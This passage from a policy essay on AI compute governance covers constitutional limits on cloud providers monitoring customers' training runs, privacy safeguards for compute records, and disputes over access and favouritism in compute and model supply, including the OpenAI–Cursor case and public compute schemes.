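US law may treat these levels of data very differently. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies it to cloud providers in five steps:

1. The amendment restricts the government, so it restricts a provider only when the provider acts as the government's agent.
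2. A provider may become an agent if it inspects customers' data because the law tells it to, with no business reason of its own.
3. Customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect it to stay private, but they have no such expectation for usage totals.
4. Customers probably don't give up that expectation by accepting a provider's standard terms.
5. A law that made providers inspect encrypted data without a warrant could therefore be unconstitutional, while a law that made them report totals would probably be valid.

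US courts have not settled how much privacy customers can expect for data in the cloud, so Lu reasons mainly from cases about phones, email and child sexual abuse material.

**Agency.** US law requires online platforms to report abuse material that they find, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because no law required the scans. Lu applies the same distinction to compute. A draft US rule of 2024 would have required providers to report foreign customers' training runs that they knew about, but not to search for them, so it would not have made providers government agents. A duty to monitor all training for malicious purposes might make them agents, because no major provider is publicly known to examine training in that much detail already.

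The boundary is hard to predict because some courts ask mainly what the company intended, while others ask whether the government compelled it. A provider could cite its acceptable-use policy as a business reason for monitoring. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough.

Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file that a provider's software has flagged but none of its employees has opened. The same dispute could arise if software flagged a training run and officials then wanted to see the data. The provider could have its staff review the data first, but without its own business reason for the review, it would look more like an agent of the government.

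**Totals and content.** In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers can't expect privacy in the numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. Lu puts compute purchases and usage logs in the same category, while encrypted data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while the chips process it.

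Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language than to a lock, and that the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected such writing from translation. Lu cites the reply that hardly anyone can guess a key, although anyone can learn a language. The lock comparison seems better because a customer who keeps the key has shut other people out.

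The law on detailed activity readings is less certain than Lu's treatment of usage logs suggests. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. Phone companies keep these records for business, and the records contain no conversations, but they reveal a great deal about a person's life. A developer could argue that second-by-second readings of power and traffic are similarly revealing. The government could answer that people can hardly live without a phone, whereas a company chooses to rent 10,000 chips.

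Courts also disagree about whether users give up privacy by accepting terms of service. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a court held that a user had consented to a search of his files by accepting Microsoft's terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that email users could still expect privacy even though the provider's terms allowed it to access their messages. The big three cloud providers leave customers in control of their data and don't announce that they will monitor it for the police, so Lu doubts that their current terms amount to consent.

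Providers could change their terms, however. A company that spends millions of dollars on compute and employs lawyers could not convincingly plead that it hadn't read them, though Lu points out that many people scroll past such terms. It could argue more convincingly that it had no real choice if a law had pushed every large provider to adopt the same clause.

### Reports and backdoors as compelled speech

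Lu defends the providers themselves with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts generally let governments require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is not excessive. The date of a training run and the number of chip-hours it used would qualify. A provider's judgement that a customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because it is partly opinion. The 2024 draft rule depended on this kind of judgement and left the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to make it.

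Lu also argues that the government would be compelling speech if it made a provider write software to decrypt customers' data. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, after a judge ordered it to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never decided the matter.

The First Amendment argument is the weakest part of Lu's case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code, but that case concerned an academic who wanted to share his code with other people, whereas nobody reads a backdoor running inside a data centre. Lu replies that encryption also expresses a provider's public commitment to privacy, which a backdoor would force the provider to contradict. But by that reasoning, a bank could advertise secrecy and then refuse to report suspicious payments. Lu makes a more persuasive practical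 objection that a backdoor would expose every customer, while a malicious customer could escape inspection by adding its own encryption.

### Are totals enough?

Supporters of compute regulation can reply that most proposals need only totals and metadata. Lu agrees that a scheme limited to objective usage figures would avoid most of the constitutional problems. Supporters are right about training thresholds, capacity limits and the provisioning audit, none of which requires anyone to open a customer's files.

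It is less convincing for rules about what customers do with compute. For example, BIS would need at least activity readings, and perhaps code, to check that a data centre qualifies for the US rule's exception for recommender systems. Because the rule also covers work done for Chinese and other listed companies, a data centre may have to ask a Japanese customer to disclose who will receive its model. The recipient's identity is a commercial secret that counting chips would not reveal.

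Executive Order 14110 went further and asked developers whether they had trained large models mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A usage total could not confirm their answers. Heim and colleagues also suggest that future rules might consider a model's training data, its architecture, its access to the internet and how independently it can act. These would probably be better guides to danger than compute alone, but they all require more information about the customer.

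Lu describes the same trade-off: the figures that are easiest to collect without invading privacy are not the ones most closely related to risk. A government that starts by collecting totals may therefore come under pressure to ask for more. If the law specified which data it could collect, the government would at least have to make that change openly.

### Meters that answer to Washington or Beijing

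The constitutional argument helps foreign customers least. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from a search by US agents. Foreign companies using data centres abroad, which face the closest scrutiny under the November 2026 rule, may therefore have little constitutional protection against it.

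Heim and colleagues give reasons to distrust both the Chinese and US governments. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese companies and citizens to help the country's intelligence services when asked. In 2022, the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. The United States passed a law in 2018 to help it obtain data that American cloud companies store abroad. A customer can't avoid these powers just by choosing a data centre in a third country, because the powers depend on who controls the operator.

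According to Lu, Microsoft says it builds no backdoors into its products and gives no government its encryption keys, and Amazon says it discloses customers' content only when the law or a binding order requires it. These promises leave room for legal demands and mainly protect content, so they do little to reassure a customer that fears a foreign government will learn the size of its training runs.

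The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy from US surveillance. Heim and colleagues suggest that US providers could report customers in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with Washington. A German developer might find this easier to accept, since German law would govern what German authorities passed on. Customers in countries without such an agreement would gain little.

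Some host countries want their own records. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These figures describe sites, so they are less intrusive than US checks on each customer's owners, unless one customer fills a whole site.

### Safeguards

Collecting as little data as possible is the simplest protection, because nobody can steal or demand a record that doesn't exist. A regulator could exempt customers below a threshold, set a date for deleting old records and refuse data it doesn't need. An export auditor, for instance, needs a chip's identity and location but not its temperature, even if the customer finds the temperature useful for maintenance.

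Aggregation hides individual customers' compute use well when there are many customers, but poorly in frontier AI, where there are few. If two developers use nearly all the compute in a region, each can subtract its own use from the published total to estimate the other's. National statistics offices often withhold figures that depend on one or two companies, and a compute regulator would have to do the same.

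Warrants are most useful for limiting governments' access. Officials could receive totals routinely but would need a judge's approval to see traffic records or content. Companies also need a way to contest demands for their ordinary business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to seek neutral review before the city punishes them for refusing to show police their guest registers. Such protection does less against secret intelligence orders, because the customer may never learn of them.

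**Separate custody** means dividing the records so that no one person or organisation sees everything. A cloud provider could keep the records from its model developers and log each time an employee opened them. Two custodians could also split the records, with one holding customers' names and code numbers and the other holding the usage for each number. But only a few companies can afford the largest clusters, so an expert might recognise such a customer from its usage alone.

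Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it had stayed below a limit without revealing the total. The regulator would need to fix its questions in advance. Otherwise, it could keep asking whether the total was above or below a new number, and ten answers would narrow any range to about a thousandth of its original width. Confidential computing can offer a similar benefit. Heim and colleagues note that it could stop governments from forcing providers to hand over sensitive data, because providers would not have access to that data. Customers would still have to trust the company that made the chip.

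These safeguards suit the possible operators differently:

| Operator | Main privacy risk | Most useful safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Its own developers learn about a rival's work | Separate custody, with outside audits of who opened the records | The provider still needs chip-hours for billing |
| Chipmaker | One company sees many providers' fleets | Signed usage receipts that the customer keeps | The chipmaker still controls the hardware's keys |
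| Government | Officials reuse the records for intelligence or trade policy | Legal limits on collection, and warrants for anything beyond totals | Foreign customers may have no right to object |
| Neutral body | One theft or court order exposes many companies | Proofs or totals in place of detailed logs | Few customers are large, so totals can identify them |

### A neutral body is still within reach of the law

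A neutral body is the safest choice against commercial misuse because it has no model to improve and no chips to sell. But a private auditor in the United States would have to obey American courts, as a cloud provider does, and one in China would have to obey Chinese intelligence law. To protect foreign customers, the body's location and legal status would matter as much as its ownership.

US courts might treat a compute auditor as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court decided that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private non-profit, was a government entity or agent. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the centre, and an auditor that received compulsory reports might be in a similar position. Government status could give American customers more constitutional protection when the auditor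 examined their data, but it would make the auditor's claim to independence less credible abroad.

Companies can also abandon promises of neutrality in a crisis. In 2017, Microsoft proposed that large technology companies act as a "Digital Switzerland" and refuse to take sides in cyberattacks between states. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian government networks. It had good reasons, but a customer in a country at odds with Washington could reasonably conclude that the company would not hold to such a policy in a crisis.

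A treaty could give an international agency's records stronger protection, because member states usually agree that their courts and police may not search such an agency's archives. But a treaty would not keep out spies. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American agents had worked undercover on United Nations weapons-inspection teams in Iraq. States that agreed to data-centre inspections would therefore have good reason to keep the underlying records on site and let inspectors take away only the result of each check.

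## Who gets compute when the operator also directs it?

A company that only counts compute can overcharge customers or leak their secrets. If it also decides which jobs run, it can keep customers from building anything. Its ownership may lead it to favour its own products, refuse to serve someone, or set queues and prices that suit some customers better than others.

### Access to compute and access to models

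A start-up that wants to train a model can get chips from any cloud provider with enough free capacity. If it instead builds an app on one of OpenAI's closed models, it needs OpenAI's permission, because OpenAI doesn't release the weights and the start-up can't run the model without them, however many chips it rents. With an open-weight model, it needs only compute.

Access to chips and access to models are linked because a developer needs chips to run its model for outsiders. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting customers. Windsurf could still rent chips from anyone, but it lost much of its access to models its users wanted.

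### Favouring in-house products

When chips are scarce, a company that both rents out compute and builds AI has to choose between its customers and its own teams. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new GPUs went first to the company's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research teams. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 39%, and she said it would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

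Hood's account shows that Microsoft put its own products ahead of some outside demand, which is normal for a company to do with machines it paid for. It doesn't show that Microsoft treated rival AI developers worse than other customers. The effect on growth looks small, but much of Azure's revenue is unrelated to GPUs, so the total could hide long delays for a few AI companies.

An operator's partners may also benefit. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic. They warned that these partnerships could affect other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it costlier for the partners to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that others lack. The staff did not find that a provider had turned away a rival to make room for its partner.

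### Refusing service: OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime.

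OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

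Musk's admission makes the concern about distillation credible, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cut off Cursor. It sells its own coding tool, Codex, and stood to gain if programmers left Cursor. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers who wanted to keep using those models could have used their own OpenAI accounts or sent requests through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic promised more compute to run Claude in Cursor.

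The cutoff never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. The tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX and its users may use the models and their output. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

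The outcome suggests that OpenAI could protect its models with stricter terms instead of a refusal, although SpaceX might not have accepted those terms without the threat of a refusal. Cursor was also unusually well placed to bargain, because it had a rich owner and sent most of its traffic to other suppliers. A small company that sent 90% of its traffic to OpenAI might not have survived the eleven weeks between the notice and the deadline. The dispute was also only about models, and OpenAI did not control the chips in SpaceX's data centres.

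### Refusing chips to neoclouds with Chinese customers

Chip sellers can do more damage by refusing service, because a neocloud without chips can't serve anyone. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies selling Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will supply no GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. The claim comes from CNBC, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Nvidia and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to CNBC.

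The sellers' condition is much stricter than the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence only above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. A neocloud in Japan could legally rent 100 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but these sellers would then refuse to supply the neocloud.

It is also stricter than the limit Nvidia had set earlier in November. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Stan and Singh) describes that limit as half of a customer's GPUs, while *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a requirement to earn 51% of revenue outside China. The difference matters if a neocloud charges Chinese customers more. One that rents them 40 of every 100 GPUs at $6 an hour, and the rest to others at $3, would meet the GPU limit but fail the revenue requirement, because 57% of its revenue would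 come from China.

The sellers' motive is understandable, because refusing all Chinese business is cheaper than checking each customer. Banks have responded to money-laundering rules in the same way, closing the accounts of whole groups of customers, such as money-transfer firms, instead of assessing them one by one. A rule that leaves some rentals legal can therefore still lead sellers to stop offering them.

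Other customers may have gained from the rule. Stan reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone on sale since it took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres that would serve Chinese companies. Asian data centres are looking for US customers, and the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month. The rule is a plausible cause of the fall, though other factors could also explain a one-month change.

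Government limits on compute can also help some operators at the expense of others. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis (2025) argued that the AI Diffusion Rule was clearly designed to favour Google, Microsoft and Amazon over foreign providers and over neoclouds in countries outside the closest US allies. BIS never enforced the rule, so its effect on competition is unknown.

### Queues and prices

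An operator can shut out a developer without refusing to serve it. A developer that must wait six months for chips, or pay twice as much as a competitor, may give up or fall too far behind to compete.

There is little public evidence about queues for compute. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts for *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), including three from large cloud companies. None was willing or able to say how many GPUs each location has, which the companies treat as highly confidential. One expert said that cloud providers had succeeded in appearing "almost omnipotent", although some locations have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them. A customer who is told that a site is full cannot check whether it is full for everyone.

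Prices are easier to see, but charging everyone the same price doesn't treat them equally. If a chip-hour costs a provider $2 and sells for $5, an outside developer pays $36 million for 7.2 million chip-hours. When the provider charges its own AI team the same price, $21.6 million of that is profit for the same company, so the real cost is only $14.4 million. Putting both teams in the same queue would help the outside developer more than charging them the same price, because the company can't recover the time its own team spends waiting.

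An integrated company can also influence prices through a product that cloud customers need. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition by making it harder for Amazon and Google to win cloud customers who wanted to run Microsoft software. Microsoft disputed this. The case concerned products such as Windows Server, so it is evidence of how a cloud company may use a strong position in another market, not of how any company prices AI chips.

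### Where the chips are, and who can govern them

A country is in some ways like a customer. If it has no data centres, its developers have to rent compute from abroad, and its government has no machines within its borders to inspect.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to map the world's AI compute by taking a census of cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres in one area. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every region as of October 2023. For each region, they recorded whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips, from the 2017 V100 to the H100, then the most powerful.

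They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately. Only 101 of the regions, in 30 countries, offered any of these chips. China had 27 of them and the United States 22, together nearly as many as the rest of the world. The H100 was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the world into three groups:

| Group | What it hosts | Countries in October 2023 |
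|---|---|---|
| Compute North | Chips suited to training models | 17, if the A100 of 2020 is the minimum |
| Compute South | Older chips, better suited to running finished models | 13 with only the V100 |
| Compute Desert | No public cloud AI compute | All others, including 9 that had cloud regions without these chips |

The names don't match geography exactly, since Switzerland and Taiwan had only the V100 and so would belong to the South. US export controls help explain why China had mostly older chips, but not why so many other countries did. The researchers suggest that new chips may reach the United States first, and that early demand there led providers to build at a scale that attracted more demand.

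The census is more informative about who can govern AI than about who can use it. A developer in Kenya can rent chips in the Netherlands, but the Kenyan government can't send inspectors there. A government with chips in its territory can require checks at the data centre before a developer's code and data arrive. Compute North countries could use that power over training, and Compute South countries mainly over the running of finished models. A Compute Desert country would need another source of leverage, such as a market that developers don't want to lose.

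The census counted regions instead of chips, so a site with 50 GPUs counted as much as one with 50,000. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The interviewees thought better data on chip quantities would probably make the US lead look larger.

In a follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú extended the census to nine providers and more types of chip. They found 132 regions with AI chips, up from 101 in 2023, partly because the census was wider. US companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The number of host countries hardly changed, at just over 30.

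The follow-up also shows why hosting the chips may not be enough. US and Chinese companies ran about 95% of the regions, so many governments host data centres that a foreign parent company controls. Malaysia had a single region with only the V100 in 2023 and has since become one of the largest importers of AI chips. Its government can now inspect far more machines, but a US rule determines how much of that capacity Chinese companies may rent without a licence.

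### Equal-treatment duties

One remedy is to require operators to serve comparable customers, including competitors, on comparable terms. Railways and telephone companies, as "common carriers", have long had such duties. A compute provider would publish the rules for ordering its queue, apply them to its own teams, and record the reason whenever it refused or delayed a request. It could still turn away customers who didn't pay, broke the law or threatened its security, but would have to give them reasons and a chance to appeal.

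The hard part is deciding which customers are comparable. A developer that signs a five-year contract for 10,000 chips helps to pay for the data centre, so the provider has a good reason to serve it before someone who wants 100 chips tomorrow. Allowing this would leave the largest AI companies at the front of the queue, but forbidding it would make new data centres harder to finance.

A duty on model developers would have to leave them more room to refuse customers, because a customer can copy a model's abilities through distillation but can't copy a chip by renting it. In the Cursor case, OpenAI would have had to show that Musk's companies had broken its terms and that it would treat another customer with the same record the same way. It might also have had to explain why stricter terms would not be enough, which would have been hard in August because it had agreed to such terms in December.

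Rules that make it easier to leave a provider complement rules that require equal treatment. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch. A developer could then move its data more cheaply to a provider with a shorter queue, although free switching helps little if every provider is full.

### Separating cloud and AI businesses

US law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose stronger measures in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them also compete in the layers above. Besides equal-treatment rules and public alternatives, Narechania and Sitaraman recommend structural separation, which bars a company that controls one layer from owning businesses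 that depend on that layer.

In 1906 the US Congress largely prohibited railways from carrying goods they had produced themselves, because railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal. A comparable rule for AI would force Google to choose between renting out compute and building models. It might also force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic. Operators would then have no models of their own to favour, so a regulator would no longer have to examine every queue for favouritism.

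Even after separation, operators would have reasons to favor some customers over others. CoreWeave, a neocloud that grew without a large AI business of its own, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. A provider in that position has a strong incentive to keep its main customer happy, even at the expense of that customer's rivals.

Defenders of integrated companies reply that these companies use machines more efficiently. Demand for a chatbot falls at night, and a company that also trains models can train on the idle chips. If 4,000 of 10,000 H100s are free on average, a month of training on them provides about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Google's ordinary servers provide evidence of this kind of saving. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), Verma and colleagues calculated that running urgent and less urgent work on separate machines would require 20–30%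 more machines in a typical cluster.

But the saving comes from running different kinds of work on the same machines, which doesn't require one company to own all the work. An independent cloud provider could sell its night-time capacity cheaply to developers who don't mind interruptions. The integrated company has a greater advantage when a job depends on details it wouldn't share with outsiders, such as how its next chip will work or when its next model will be ready.

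The investment argument against separation is stronger. Microsoft, Amazon and Google can buy chips before they have outside customers because their own products will use any spare capacity. They have also financed developers that might not otherwise have been able to pay for frontier training runs. If separation removed these incentives, everyone could end up with equal access to a smaller supply. Independent neoclouds have also raised large sums, but often because they had contracts with these same companies, so their growth doesn't show how much they would build without those contracts.

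### Publicly allocated compute

Governments can also give out compute themselves. The United States, the EU and India have each built a scheme for this, and they divide the work between the state and private companies in different ways:

| | US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | EuroHPC's AI Factories | IndiaAI Compute Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | US-based researchers and teachers | European start-ups and smaller companies, with separate calls for researchers | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
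| How it chooses | Reviewers assess the project and its need for the resource | Quick checks for small requests, expert review for large ones | Officials approve requests, with a separate competition for developers of large models |
| What users receive | GPU-hours, node-hours (use of a whole server) or cloud credit, depending on the supplier | GPU-hours | GPU-hours at a discount of up to 40% |
| Who runs the machines | Universities, national laboratories and companies | Public supercomputing centres | Private cloud providers |
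| Reported scale | More than 400 research teams by August 2025 | 19 sites selected by October 2025 | About 38,000 GPUs by the end of 2025 |

The scale figures count different things, so they can't show which scheme supplies the most compute. NAIRR's awards are difficult to add up because there is no fixed exchange rate between a dollar of cloud credit and an hour on a university's server. EuroHPC's awards are simpler to add up because they are made in GPU-hours. Its AI Factories offer up to 5,000 GPU-hours to companies that want to experiment and up to 50,000 through a fast procedure, while companies that need more go through a fuller review. As a project's jobs run, the supercomputer's scheduling software deducts the hours from the project's allowance.

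EuroHPC's fast procedure allows 50,000 GPU-hours. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. India has made far larger awards to a few companies. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI as the first company to build a large Indian model and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, roughly 360 times the EuroHPC allowance. Whoever sets the size of awards in a public scheme therefore decides whether it supports many small projects or a few that approach the frontier.

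How users pay also affects how well they check the meter. An Indian start-up still pays at least 60% of the price, so it has a reason to object if the provider bills too many hours. A researcher with free cloud credit has less reason to object, at least until the credit runs out. The agency that funds the credit would have to check the provider's count itself.

Public allocation has its own forms of favouritism. Expert reviewers may prefer teams with a record of similar work, and officials may prefer national champions or projects that suit the current government. But a public scheme can publish its criteria, its awards and the share of applicants it turned down, which a private cloud company has little reason to do.

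### Evidence that would settle the argument

The most useful evidence would be denial rates and waiting times for different types of customer. For every large request, providers could report how many chips the customer wanted, when and where it wanted them, how long it waited and what it paid. They would also report whether the customer was an in-house team, a company in which the provider had invested, a rival AI developer or none of these. A regulator or neutral auditor could hold the individual records and publish only the averages.

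Average denial rates could mislead auditors. Suppose a provider refuses 10% of small requests and 40% of large ones, whoever makes them. If its partners make 100 requests and 10 are large, it refuses 13. If rival developers make 100 requests and 60 are large, it refuses 28. The rivals' denial rate is more than twice as high, even though the provider treats both groups alike. Auditors would therefore have to compare requests of similar size, location, notice and contract length.

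Auditors could also test for favoritism when a cloud provider invests in an AI developer. They could check whether the developer's rivals begin to wait longer for compute than they did before, and longer than they do at providers that made no such investment. For small requests, a regulator could use test customers who ask for the same chips on the same day under different company names.

Denial rates would miss customers who never apply. If a neocloud stops serving Chinese companies because its chip supplier told it to, its records may show no refusals. Auditors would need to look at suppliers' conditions and customers who left, as well as rejected requests.

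The same records could test the case for integration. If integrated companies use chips better and build more of them, then outside customers should wait no longer and pay no more at Google or Microsoft than at an independent provider. In that case, published queue rules and occasional audits would probably be enough. If comparable rivals consistently waited longer than in-house teams and partners, regulators would have good grounds to impose an equal-treatment duty. Separation could harm investment more than that duty would, so the case for it would depend on whether the gap persisted after regulators had enforced the duty.
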